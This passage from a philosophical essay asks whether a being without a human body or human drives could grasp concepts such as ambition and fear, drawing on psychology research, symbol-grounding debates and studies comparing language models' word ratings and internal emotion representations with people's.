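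This would work as long as somebody could state what to suppose. Chess has a rulebook that defines checkmate, but people have never written down everything that matters to them about danger, loyalty and shame, or how much each matters in a given case. If McDowell is right, they couldn't do so in neutral terms. The being could start with a few principles and add another whenever it got a case wrong, so its judgments might come very close to people's in familiar situations. It would be most likely to misjudge situations that nobody had discussed, such as the first time someone ended an engagement by text message.

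## Ambition as a worked example

Ambition combines things any rational being might have, such as a plan, with things some might lack, such as a wish for admiration. It is also a thick concept, because someone who calls a politician ambitious usually means to praise or criticise him as well as describe him. Pettigrove (2007), in *Ambitions*, calls it "a curiously neglected topic in ethics". Machiavelli, Locke and Rousseau considered it one of the greatest threats to political security, yet philosophers from Plato to Santayana seldom discussed it for more than a few paragraphs.

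### Definitions of ambition

In *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), the management researchers Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller define ambition as a persistent and general striving for success, attainment and accomplishment. They analysed records of 717 highly intelligent people followed over seven decades. The more ambitious people got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. Conscientious, outgoing and emotionally stable people tended to be more ambitious, as did people whose parents had prestigious occupations. The headline of the university's announcement, *Go-getters fall short in happiness and health, new study shows* (Chapla, 2012), overstates the findings on health, since the paper reports no significant overall effect of ambition on mortality.

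By this definition, someone could be ambitious alone on an island. Burton (2024) disagrees in *The Psychology and Philosophy of Ambition*. He thinks ambitious people strive mainly to distinguish themselves from others, so it would make little sense for the last person on earth to be ambitious. If he is right, a being that doesn't care how it compares with others will have much more trouble grasping the concept.

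Burton defines ambition as a desire for achievement combined with a willingness to work towards it. A man who spends 40 years wanting to be a concert pianist without ever touching a piano has a desire but no ambition. Determination, like ambition, involves work, but its goal can be small, such as finishing a jigsaw. Burton adds that ambition is a lasting trait, since ambitious people who reach one goal soon set themselves another.

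Greedy people want to have more, whereas ambitious people want to achieve more. Winning the lottery would please a greedy novelist but would not fulfill her ambition to write a great book. Greed and ambition can still look alike morally. Peter Levine, who writes about civic life, describes a view on which ambition, like greed, may discredit people even when it leads them to make valuable products.

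The philosopher Agnes Callard contrasts ambition with aspiration. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she said that ambition means trying to improve one's lot through a large change whose value one fully grasps in advance, such as becoming president or making a million dollars. Someone who aspires is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. For example, a student might listen to symphonies partly for a good grade while trying to become a person who loves them. Callard admits that she is partly stipulating these definitions. She also thinks ambition can turn into aspiration, as when a man enters a career for what he expects to get out of it and discovers how much he has to learn about that way of life.

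### What each part depends on

Suppose the being on the barren moon, which doesn't age and wants to map the moon's caves, also doesn't care about rank. It doesn't mind whether it has mapped more caves than its copies have, or whether anyone admires its maps.

An ambition requires a long-range goal, and any agent that can make and carry out plans can have one. The goal must also be high, but a being can judge that relative to its own abilities. For example, mapping every cave under the surface is a bold plan for a being with two arms and a rope.

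Effort and sacrifice also come with agency in general. Minsky pointed out that any agent with limited time and materials has to give up some things to get others. What it gives up depends on how it lives. Ambitious people lose sleep and miss their children's birthdays. The being has no children, but it might spend a century underground, away from a companion it is attached to.

The limited lifetime comes from human biology. A gymnast has only a few years to win a medal, and a politician who has lost three elections may not live to fight many more. Some people also want their achievements to outlast them, and Goebel's *Ambition* treats ambition as a longing for immortal fame. The being could be in a hurry if a shaft were about to collapse, but nothing in its life resembles realising at 50 that one will never conduct an orchestra.

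Comparing oneself with others requires a society, and people care a great deal about how they compare. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Some people would accept having less of something as long as others had less still. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) cite evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* that people would rather be more attractive than those around them than be more attractive in absolute terms. People cared least about comparison when the good was holiday time, which is harder for others to see. The being lives among its copies and doesn't compare itself with them, so a society alone isn't enough to produce concern about comparison.

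The wish for recognition is closely related, but a person can have either wish without the other. A runner may want to beat her rivals even if nobody is watching, and a nurse may want thanks without wanting more of it than other nurses get. Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. In a survey they cite, seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. Filing clerks, for instance, preferred to be called "data storage specialists".

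Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is a fundamental motive in every culture. Other psychologists leave it out of their lists of basic motives, and some think it comes from the need to belong. Anderson and colleagues reply that people try not to look like conformists, even though being similar to others helps them make friends.

The desire for high status may have both biological and social causes. High status probably helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, as it helps many other social animals. It also brings attention, privileges and access to scarce resources, so people would have reason to want it even if they hadn't inherited the desire.

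Experiments with hormones give only limited support to the biological explanation. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* reports a placebo-controlled experiment with 243 participants, in which testosterone strengthened men's preference for prestigious brands over less prestigious ones of similar quality. *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference* found no such effect in 64 men, though an experiment that small could easily have missed it. Even a reliable effect would show only how the desire works in human males, and a being without hormones might want status for some other reason.

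The being on the moon has little reason to want status. Just after copying, the being and its copy have the same skills, so neither gains anything by deferring to the other. Years later, one of them may know the western caves better, and the others would benefit from following its advice there. That being would then have status by Anderson and colleagues' definition without having wanted it.

Fear of failure comes from the human nervous system, but much of what people fear is failing in front of others. Anderson and colleagues cite a review of 208 studies in which people released more than three times as much of the stress hormone cortisol when others might judge them as when nobody would, such as during a hard test taken in private. The being may dread losing its maps in a rockfall, but it would not feel worse because a copy was watching.

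Finally, whether people praise or blame one another for being ambitious depends almost entirely on society. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, found that people give less respect to colleagues who seem to want status, mainly because they think such colleagues are selfish. In an experiment, 606 people read about a hard-working, pleasant colleague called Kevin or Katherine. They gave the colleague less status if the description attributed this conduct to a desire for status than if it mentioned no motive. In a survey of 352 workers, those who seemed to want status tended to have slightly less of it, and the link was stronger for women (-0.25) than for men (-0.09), where 0 would mean no link.

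The table shows what the being could do with each part, given what it wants and how it lives. The entries are inferences from the thought experiment and assume that the being has read widely about people.

| Part of ambition | Depends mainly on | Can the being describe it? | Can it apply it to new cases? | Could it feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range goal | General agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
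| Effort and sacrifice | General agency | Yes | Mostly, though it may misjudge what a sacrifice costs a person | Partly; it can miss a companion but not a night's sleep |
| Limited lifetime | Human biology | Yes | Mostly, though it may overlook a hurry that nobody mentions | Only as a deadline |
| Comparison with others | Human society, probably with biological roots | Yes | When people compete openly | No |
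| Wish for recognition | Human society and biology | Yes | When it knows whose opinion counts | No |
| Fear of failure | Biology for the fear, society for much of what people fear | Yes | Mostly | Partly; it can dread losing its maps but not looking incompetent |
| Praise or blame for ambition | Human society | Yes | When it knows the local standards | Partly; it could admire a bold plan but not resent a social climber |

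### Macbeth and a scientist who hides her hopes

In Shakespeare's play, three witches tell the Scottish general Macbeth that he will be king. He murders King Duncan and takes the throne, though he admits that his only motive is "vaulting ambition". The being could follow the plan and see that Macbeth hurries because Duncan has just named his own son as heir. But it would probably wonder what Macbeth wanted the crown for, since he says almost nothing about what he would do as king. A being that wants things in order to get on with its maps might keep looking for a further purpose.

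The being might also misread the next murder. The witches have said that the descendants of Macbeth's friend Banquo will be kings, so Macbeth sends men to kill Banquo and his son. The being would understand why Macbeth wants to silence Banquo, who suspects what happened to Duncan. But it might expect Macbeth to spare the boy, who suspects nothing and could hardly take the throne for years. Macbeth can't bear the thought of having killed Duncan for the benefit of another man's children. A being that never thinks about who will come after it would be unlikely to guess that kings care about this, though it could learn it from history books.

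Stern (2024), in *Fair or Foul*, asks whether Lady Macbeth is right that only people with the "illness" of ambition achieve the highest goals. She complains that her husband has ambition but lacks the "illness", meaning wickedness, that should go with it. The being could learn from her speech that ambition differs from ruthlessness, since she sees only ambition in Macbeth.

Macbeth is an easy case in one respect, because he explains himself to the audience. Suppose instead that a scientist has worked for years on a famous problem, but tells her colleagues it is only a sideline and changes the subject when anyone mentions prizes. If the being had read Choi and Anderson's results, it could work out why she might hide her hopes. It might also know that her salary is a poor guide to how her colleagues see her, because Anderson and colleagues describe a university research group in which status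 depended on technical skill and not on income.

The being would find it harder to tell the scientist from a colleague who works just as late but only wants to know the answer. The difference might not appear until a rival published the solution first. The colleague would enjoy reading the paper, while the scientist would write the rival a generous note and then lie awake. The being resembles the colleague, since it would be glad if a copy finished the last map. Left to itself, it would probably expect the scientist to be relieved that somebody had solved the problem.

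With enough examples of disappointed scientists, the being could learn to expect the sleepless night and to look for earlier signs, such as how often she checked what her rival had published. But people can usually guess how she feels as soon as they hear about the rival's paper, because most of them have wanted to be first at something.

### A vice that became a virtue

Humans have not agreed about ambition either. William Casey King's *Ambition, a History* (2013) traces how views of it changed. According to Olsen's (2013) review of the book, ancient writers linked ambition with rebellion and vice, and Augustine and Thomas Aquinas made it a Christian sin. Most people in sixteenth-century England still considered it one. Francis Bacon thought ambition was dangerous but that one ambitious man could hold another in check. James Madison later used the same idea to defend the American system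 of government, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". King argues that after the American Revolution people had to stop regarding ambition as a sin, because otherwise independence itself would have been sinful.

The change was less complete than this summary suggests. Brennan (1991) says in *Ambition and Careerism* that the Greeks, by Aristotle's own admission, had only a pejorative word for ambition. But Aristotle also says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people sometimes praise a lover of honour and sometimes blame him, so the Greek attitude was already mixed. Olsen notes that in nineteenth-century America, ambition was a virtue only in a small group of white men. Choi and Anderson's results suggest that people still penalise ambition more in women. Choi and Anderson also mention that the Navajo and the Zuni have traditionally kept people who strongly desire status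 out of positions of authority.

An Elizabethan preacher and a modern careers adviser would disagree about whether ambition is good, but they could agree that Macbeth had it. They seem to share the concept and differ about its value. A rational being with a different body could learn both verdicts, and the century and country each belongs to. But the preacher and the adviser have both felt the desire for rank, which the being has not, and that desire is why one warns against ambition and the other recommends it.

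People who say they have no ambition are a better comparison. Burton points out that a lack of ambition isn't in itself a bad state, whereas the opposite of hope is despair. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which some participants preferred a lower-status position, such as assistant in an art gallery instead of owner. The researchers think such people choose low rank because they believe the group expects it. That may explain the experiments on teams, but it doesn't show that everyone who is content with low rank secretly wants a higher one.

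A contented assistant can tell that her brother is ambitious, perhaps before he does, so a person can apply the concept well without wanting rank. But she probably wanted to win a race at school, or minded when a teacher praised someone else's drawing. Like Hume's mild-mannered man, she has felt a weaker version of what she needs to understand. The being has not felt even this weaker version, so her success doesn't show that it would do equally well.

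### Whether the being lacks anything important

The best argument that the being lacks nothing important is that it is ambitious itself. It has set itself the enormous task of completing a map, gives up other things for it and would start another task if it finished. That satisfies Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's definition, which doesn't mention rank. It also fits Callard's, since the being knows exactly what it will get out of a complete map.

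People also encourage ambition without appealing to rank. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, argues that helping more people is always better than helping fewer, while many personal goals matter less beyond a certain point. Someone who wants to help others therefore has more reason to take a small chance of helping a great many. A being that didn't care about rank could follow this argument and act on it. Choi and Anderson likewise separate the desire for achievement from the desire for status, though both can make people work hard. The being has the desire for achievement. It could say that people often add a desire for status to ambition, and that it understands this desire well enough to discuss it.

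On the other side, one can argue that the being has only a big project, not an ambition. The word comes from the Latin *ambitio*, which originally meant going around asking for votes, and Burton thinks ambition is still mainly about distinguishing oneself. Ambitious people often pursue rank as an end in itself. *Pyrrhic victories* gives the example of auction bidders, who may pay far more for something than it is worth to them and so lose money by winning. The being could explain this only as a mistake, or as a desire that it knows people have. It would not see why winning could seem worth the price even for a moment.

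This argument also answers the claim that rank is an addition. Without rank, nothing separates Macbeth from a man who simply wants to govern Scotland, or the scientist from her colleague in the next office. People find the word most useful in these cases, because they use the difference to decide whom to trust with a secret or a promotion. In *The Cost of Ambition*, the theologian Volf urges people to strive for excellence instead of superiority. The being already does this, but Volf's title uses "ambition" to mean striving for superiority.

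The being might decide that it ought to care about rank, perhaps to understand its human friends better. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that reaching such a conclusion isn't the same as acquiring the value. Someone who decides, given her other values, that she ought to value political activism may still not care about it. The being could similarly become convinced that prizes matter and still feel nothing when a copy won one.

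Levine mentions that ambition may be two or more different things, and ordinary usage somewhat supports this. People speak of an ambitious plan to map the caves and an ambitious colleague who makes sure the director sees her working late. A plan can be ambitious even if nobody involved cares who gets the credit, so that use of the word would be directly meaningful to the being. It would have a detached understanding of what people mean when they call the colleague ambitious. It could describe her accurately and often predict what she will do, but it would have learnt from people why she wants the director to notice.

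## What language models recover from human writing

The being on the barren moon learnt about ambitious colleagues by reading about them, and large language models learn about nearly everything that way. A model trained only on text has never been hungry or wanted a promotion, yet it can write about both at length. If it thinks at all, it is the closest existing example of a thinker that learnt human concepts without a human body or drives.

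A program first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The model estimates which token will come next, and the program compares the estimate with the actual token and adjusts the model's settings to make the right one more probable. After hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "hungry" and "starving", have similar vectors. Developers usually then train the model on people's judgments of its answers, and many recent models have also been trained on images.

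### An octopus on a telegraph cable

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition contains only more words she doesn't know, so she never learns what any of them mean. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to introduce the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a computer's symbols could have meaning in themselves and not just to the people who read them. Grounding is the connection of words or symbols to perception, action, feeling or the world, and not only to other words. Harnad proposed grounding symbols by linking them to sensory representations of things.

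The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that language models face this problem too, because a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning from it. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and the training text contains only the language.

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the remaining castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send back the sort of praise it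 has seen before. It could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When she is later running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

The story supports a prediction about behavior as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the octopus. Their octopus resembles Feigl's Martian, whose predictions are perfect by stipulation, and its messages cannot show whether it means anything by them.

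The octopus also has less to learn from than a language model because it has overheard only two people. A model has processed thousands of people's descriptions of what coconuts look like, how heavy they are and how to open them. Somebody who had read all this could probably pick out her first coconut at a market stall, but she would be relying on having seen other round, brown and hairy things. A text-only model cannot see the stall.

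### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether a being could think if it had never been able to sense anything, including its own body. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined someone similar, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna held that this man would still be sure that he existed. But the floating man's senses are only blocked, while a pure thinker has never had senses or mental images.

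Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible in three steps:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable. One can imagine a computer that has no inputs and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No one has found a good reason of this kind.

The most important possible reason to think that pure thinkers, beings that think without senses, are impossible is that thinking might have a hidden nature that involves the senses, as water turned out to be H2O. A Martian or a machine that seemed to think would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that the concept of thinking is not so closely tied to human beings, and that even a schminking machine would be on a par with a thinking person. A strong form of concept empiricism would also rule out pure thinkers,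 because it holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for the concept of red but not for the concept of two.

Chalmers's argument that a pure thinker is possible starts from the claim that a mind without sensations or images is conceivable. Some readers may reject that claim, and he offers the argument as an overview rather than a proof. His account of what a pure thinker would lack is more useful here because it doesn't depend on whether one could exist. Such a thinker could think about numbers, causes, truth and itself, and could wonder what was causing its thoughts. It could not fully possess the concepts of red, loud or painful, and perhaps not those of walking or dancing. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, and might get an idea of time by noticing that one thought follows another.

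Language would give a pure thinker many more concepts. Most people who think about Barack Obama have only heard or read about him, and a pure thinker that could exchange messages with people could come to think about him in the same way. Chalmers considers such a being the best parallel to a language model. It could use the word "red" knowledgeably, but only by deference, as Mary does before her release. He concludes that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think, though he does not claim that they do.

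Chalmers takes his examples of missing concepts from sensation and bodily action. Emotional concepts are harder to classify. Fear seems to belong with pain, because it has a characteristic feel. The long-range goal in an ambition seems easy for a pure thinker to grasp. Whether a pure thinker could fully grasp the wish for admiration depends on whether someone can want admiration without ever having felt pleased or hurt.

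### A link to the world without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that writers on language models call "grounding". The word "dog" may be linked to actual dogs, to sensory and motor representations such as the image of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to what a listener takes it to mean, or to a store of facts about dogs. They argue that only the link to actual dogs can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four link one representation to another. Something must also make an image of a dog represent dogs, so Harnad's own proposal doesn't solve the problem by itself.

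Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that set two conditions for a representation to refer to something in the world. It must carry information about the thing through a chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection or learning that makes some uses of it correct and others mistaken. A model's causal chain runs through the people who wrote its training text. Most people can similarly think about enriched uranium, though they have never been near it, because others have told them about it.

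Coelho Mollo and Millière find this history in the later stage of training, when people rank a model's answers. The rankers are often told to prefer truthful answers, so the training rewards the model for matching the facts. If the model then writes "Paris is in Italy", it has failed at a function its training gave it. It is wrong about Paris, and has not merely produced an improbable string of words.

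One objection is that people reward answers that seem true to them, so training may give a model the function of convincing people rather than being right. But children also learn words from adults who are sometimes mistaken, and nobody concludes that a child's words refer only to what adults find convincing. The objection is stronger when the people ranking the answers can't check the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that sensory data would not be enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its representation of "dog" would be linked to barking, wet fur and the motion of throwing a stick. But like a language model, it would have only records of other people's contact with dogs. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient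 for words to refer to the world.

They do not claim that language models understand anything. If they are right, a model can refer to hunger when it produces the word "hunger", as the sunlight-powered visitor could, but may not have mastered the concept. How much a model recovers of what people bring to a concept depends on how much of it people have written down, and researchers can partly measure that.

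### Rating words by smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used about 4,442 words that large groups of people had already rated. Some ratings, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, did not concern any particular sense or movement. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or parts of the body, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The researchers gave closely matching instructions to four models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

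The models did best on ratings that did not concern the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of the 28 comparisons for these ratings (four models on seven features), but only in four of 24 for the senses and two of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sense and movement results. The drop from the senses to movement was less consistent than the drop from other features to the senses. When the researchers compared how the ratings placed words relative to one another, the two Google models matched people about equally badly for the senses and movement.

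For pleasantness and excitement, all four models agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. A model can do this by giving something like the average answer, which is usually closer to each person's answer than another person's is. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models had a better felt grasp of excitement than people. The instructions for excitement were to judge how exciting "human beings think each word is", so a model needed only to know about people. The same was true of the blind Dutch speakers who rated how people experience things by sight.

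Poor scores for movement don't show that a model needs a body. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may depend more on bodily experience, or that people may simply write about it less. Few people write that they bend at the waist to smell a flower, just as sighted people may seldom mention that elephants are grey.

Training on images as well as text seemed to help GPT-4 and Gemini, which improved on the text-only models most for features closely connected with vision. The degree to which a feature was visual accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. A system could also use the information in images about how things look whether or not it had any visual experience.

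Written language contains more about the senses than the models' direct answers suggest. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple statistical models could predict Mandarin speakers' ratings of concepts from representations learnt only from language. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

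A model's answers can also come much closer to people's without any new contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. They then compared which other words the model and people rated as similar, and found that the correlation rose from 0.192 before training to 0.724 after. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on movement.

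These gains depended on the format of the training. When the researchers trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less, and on five of the 11 senses and body parts they did not improve at all. One would expect a general understanding of how things smell and feel to carry over to a new kind of task, so the result fits better with the model having learnt how people use a rating scale. It might also have learnt to use information it already had from text, which would explain why training on ratings helped with words left out of that training.

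Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's representations as more grounded. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, though, the training linked words to another kind of representation, the numerical ratings that people had written down. Someone who had never been able to smell could study a few thousand such ratings and learn to guess the next one fairly well.

### What "art" brings to mind

Rating tasks specify which features a model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) used a more open task, asking 21 models to list what abstract words brought to mind. A person might respond to "art" with a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. In the first experiment, the models listed four things for each of 293 nouns translated into English from a German study. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement,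 feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. When people re-sorted some of the answers, the results barely changed.

Chlapanis and colleagues then compared how often each word produced each kind of answer. To match people, a model had to mention feelings for the same words as they did, not just equally often overall. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, people and categories, the best model's correlation was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for two groups of people. In the first experiment, the models gave many more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states much less. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

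The same models did far better when they had to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including emotion, morality, colour and sound. The best model reached about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. The contrast looks like detached understanding, because when asked directly, the models can tell which words people connect with feelings, but they don't mention those feelings unprompted where people would. Similarly, many blind people know the colours of fruits but don't use colour when they sort them.

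The contrast may also come partly from answering style. Developers train most of these models to give helpful answers, and a helpful answer about justice looks more like an encyclopedia entry than a memory of being cheated at cards. A model might therefore have the associations and leave them out. The models received the same instructions as the human participants, but a person may be more likely than a trained assistant to take "what comes to mind" as an invitation to be personal. Researchers could ask the models to answer as an ordinary participant would, or test them before they are trained as assistants. Either test would help show how much of the gap comes from style.

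The comparison with people may also exaggerate the gap. The figure of 0.97 describes how well one group of people would match another, and groups average out individual quirks. Ten runs of one model may be more like asking one person ten times, and one person's answers would probably match a group's less well than another group's would. A fairer comparison would include individuals. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it doesn't account for why so many different models neglect feelings in the same way.

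Chlapanis and colleagues favour training as the explanation, because a system that learns by predicting words from other words will tend to produce word associations. In two small Google models, they found patterns of internal activity that tracked features such as emotion and social life, which suggests that the models contain this information. When they strengthened such patterns in one of the models, it produced more answers of the matching kind, but they note that this overrides the model's normal behaviour and doesn't close the gap.

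The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Larger models were better at rating words but not reliably better at listing what the words bring to mind. If that trend continues, later models will come close to people's ratings well before they produce lists similar to people's.

Even if the gap in the lists is real, it may not matter much for using the concepts. A person can apply the word "unjust" correctly without mentioning how injustice feels. The gap would matter if feelings helped people notice new cases, such as realizing that not being invited was an insult, but the experiments tested only what models listed.

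### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that they found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These tracked how pleasant or unpleasant the content of a conversation was, and changing them changed the model's behaviour. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning roughly that it behaves in ways modelled on how people behave under the influence of an emotion. They took no position on whether it is conscious.

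The researchers found each representation using stories the model had written about a particular emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that this method can't tell an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. Most stories about desperate people are also about people who have run out of options. An internal pattern that responded only to having no options left would show up in the same stories, and strengthening it might change the model's behavior in the same way.

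Stories in which the emotion doesn't match the situation would help to settle this. S.M., for example, led the way through a haunted house without being afraid. If the supposed fear pattern responded as strongly to an account of her visit as to one about a terrified visitor, it would look more like a representation of frightening places than of fear.

Even if the patterns do represent emotions, finding them inside a model doesn't show that the model is in the states they represent. A novelist can be content while using her concept of desperation to write about a desperate man. A model that has learnt to predict human writing needs something like that concept, because a desperate character's next words differ from a calm one's.

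The effect on behavior is more interesting because it resembles motivational pull. Irene's fear gives her an urge to get off the ice, and strengthening a pattern for desperation in Claude changes what it does. But people also act on the concept of an emotion without feeling it. A nurse who judges that a patient is panicking will lower her voice, even though she feels no panic herself. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* also discusses what it would take for Claude's states to serve the same functions as human emotions. Fear helps a person avoid injury, for example, but a language model has no body to injure.

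### What a matching answer can show

A model could match people's ratings perfectly without knowing how anything it rated feels, just as Danziger's patients could judge injuries without having felt pain. A system can learn which answers people would give about an experience if they have written enough about it or supplied enough numerical data.

A mismatch between a language model's ratings and people's ratings doesn't show that the model lacks a felt grasp of the concept. Dogs feel pain but can't rate how painful a bee sting is. A person with a headache may circle the wrong end of a pain scale. A Martian might experience flowers vividly but give ratings that make no sense to people, because its experiences differ from theirs. A language model's low scores may come from an unfamiliar task or from gaps in what people write about.

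Researchers can learn more from a person's ratings than from a language model's because they know other things about the person. S.M. rated fear as less arousing than other people did, and psychologists could connect this with her brain damage and her conduct in the pet shop. They also had good reason to think that the people they compared her with had been afraid. No one has comparable background knowledge about a language model. A model's descriptions of its own states are also weak evidence that it has them, because it learnt from enormous numbers of people's descriptions of their own.

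In principle, researchers could train a model on text with every reference to fear removed and see whether it ever described anything similar. They would have to remove ghost stories and most safety advice, and they would probably miss some indirect references. If the model still described something like fear, it might have inferred it from what people wrote about danger and running away.

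## Whether explanation can close the gap

A language model that had never read about fear would have to work out for itself that people feel something when they are in danger. A visitor from another planet could simply ask them. People might answer its questions patiently for years, and it would learn a great deal. The argument that it would still be missing something has two premises and a conclusion:

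1. An explanation gives the hearer information, which she can take in only by using concepts she already has.
2. The felt grasp of a concept is not made of such information. It consists in having had the relevant experience or being able to re-create it.
3. Therefore, explanation alone cannot supply the felt grasp.

People can learn new concepts from explanations. A child who knows what a mother and a sister are can learn what an aunt is from one sentence, but she builds the new concept out of old ones, which the argument allows. Physics is a harder case, because students can't define force or mass in words they already knew, and usually learn both together from the laws that connect them. Even so, they learn how force and mass relate to each other and to things they can measure, which is the kind of knowledge Mary had about red before she left her room.

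The claim that the felt grasp does not consist of such information is more controversial. Dennett would reject it, because he thinks a fully informed Mary would learn nothing from seeing the tomato. Lewis and Jackson (as of 1982) would accept it, though they disagreed about what she gains.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an explanation can do more than pass on information. A recipe doesn't contain a cake, but a cook who has the ingredients can use it to make one. Similarly, a good description might help a hearer imagine a new experience by drawing on ones she has had. The argument therefore works only for hearers who lack the experiences needed, and the dispute is about which new experiences a being can imagine from those it has had.

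The argument also does not cover the other parts of substantial understanding. If someone tells a man that the mushrooms in his basket are poisonous, he will put them down because he already wants to live, so motivational pull needs ingredients too. Explanation is best at helping people extend a concept to new cases, since a teacher can say what the old cases had in common.

### Defining fear in simple words

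Dictionaries tend to define "fear" as being afraid and "afraid" as feeling fear. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka tried to avoid such circles by explaining words through a small set of basic meanings. She and her colleague Cliff Goddard list about 65, such as "good", "think" and "because", which they believe people can express in every language. They explain other words in short texts, called explications, made up of these meanings.

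Wierzbicka explicates fear roughly as follows. People sometimes think, "Something bad can happen. I don't want it to happen. I want to do something because of this. I don't know if I can do anything." When people think this, they feel something bad. A frightened person feels something like that because she thinks something like that.

A visitor could use these few lines to tell fear from sadness, in which the bad thing has typically happened already, and from anger, in which somebody has usually done something bad. It could also predict that a climber will stop being afraid once she knows the rope will hold.

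But the explication identifies the feeling only as something bad that goes with certain thoughts. If the visitor felt a dull ache whenever it expected harm it might not be able to prevent, it would fit the description, yet the ache might be nothing like fear. Wierzbicka need not count this as a failure, because she was explaining what the word means. If her explication gives the whole meaning, the way fear feels accompanies the concept but isn't part of it.

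The basic vocabulary also includes "want", "feel", "body" and "die". People find these words simple because everyone has a body, wants things and will die. A mind with no body or desires would have to learn them by deference. Wierzbicka could not explain them to it in simpler words, because she chose them for having no simpler explanation. The being on the barren moon, which has maps to finish and could die in a rockfall, already has some use for "want" and "die".

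Colour words show the limits of the method even more clearly. Wierzbicka explained "red" partly by saying that people who see things of this colour can think of fire or blood. This explanation helps only someone who has seen fire or blood. Some linguists also doubt that every language has words for all the basic meanings. Even if every language does, that wouldn't show that rational beings other than humans share these meanings.

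### Describing the shape of an experience

Nagel ended his essay on the bat by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe part of an experience's character in terms that beings incapable of the experience could understand. He thought comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, and that this should be clear to anyone who had both heard a trumpet and seen red. He had more hope for descriptions of the structure of perception, although he expected them to leave something out.

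The philosopher Andrew Lee has worked out what such a description could contain. He calls a fact about experience objective if a thinker could understand it regardless of what kinds of experience that thinker could have. How red looks is not objective in this sense, but Lee argues that structural facts are. These include how many ways a family of experiences can vary, which of them are most alike, and whether one is part of another. Human colour experiences, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so one can model them as a solid in which similar colours lie close together. Understanding the model requires only some mathematics and the concept of an experience, which any being with experiences could form from its own.

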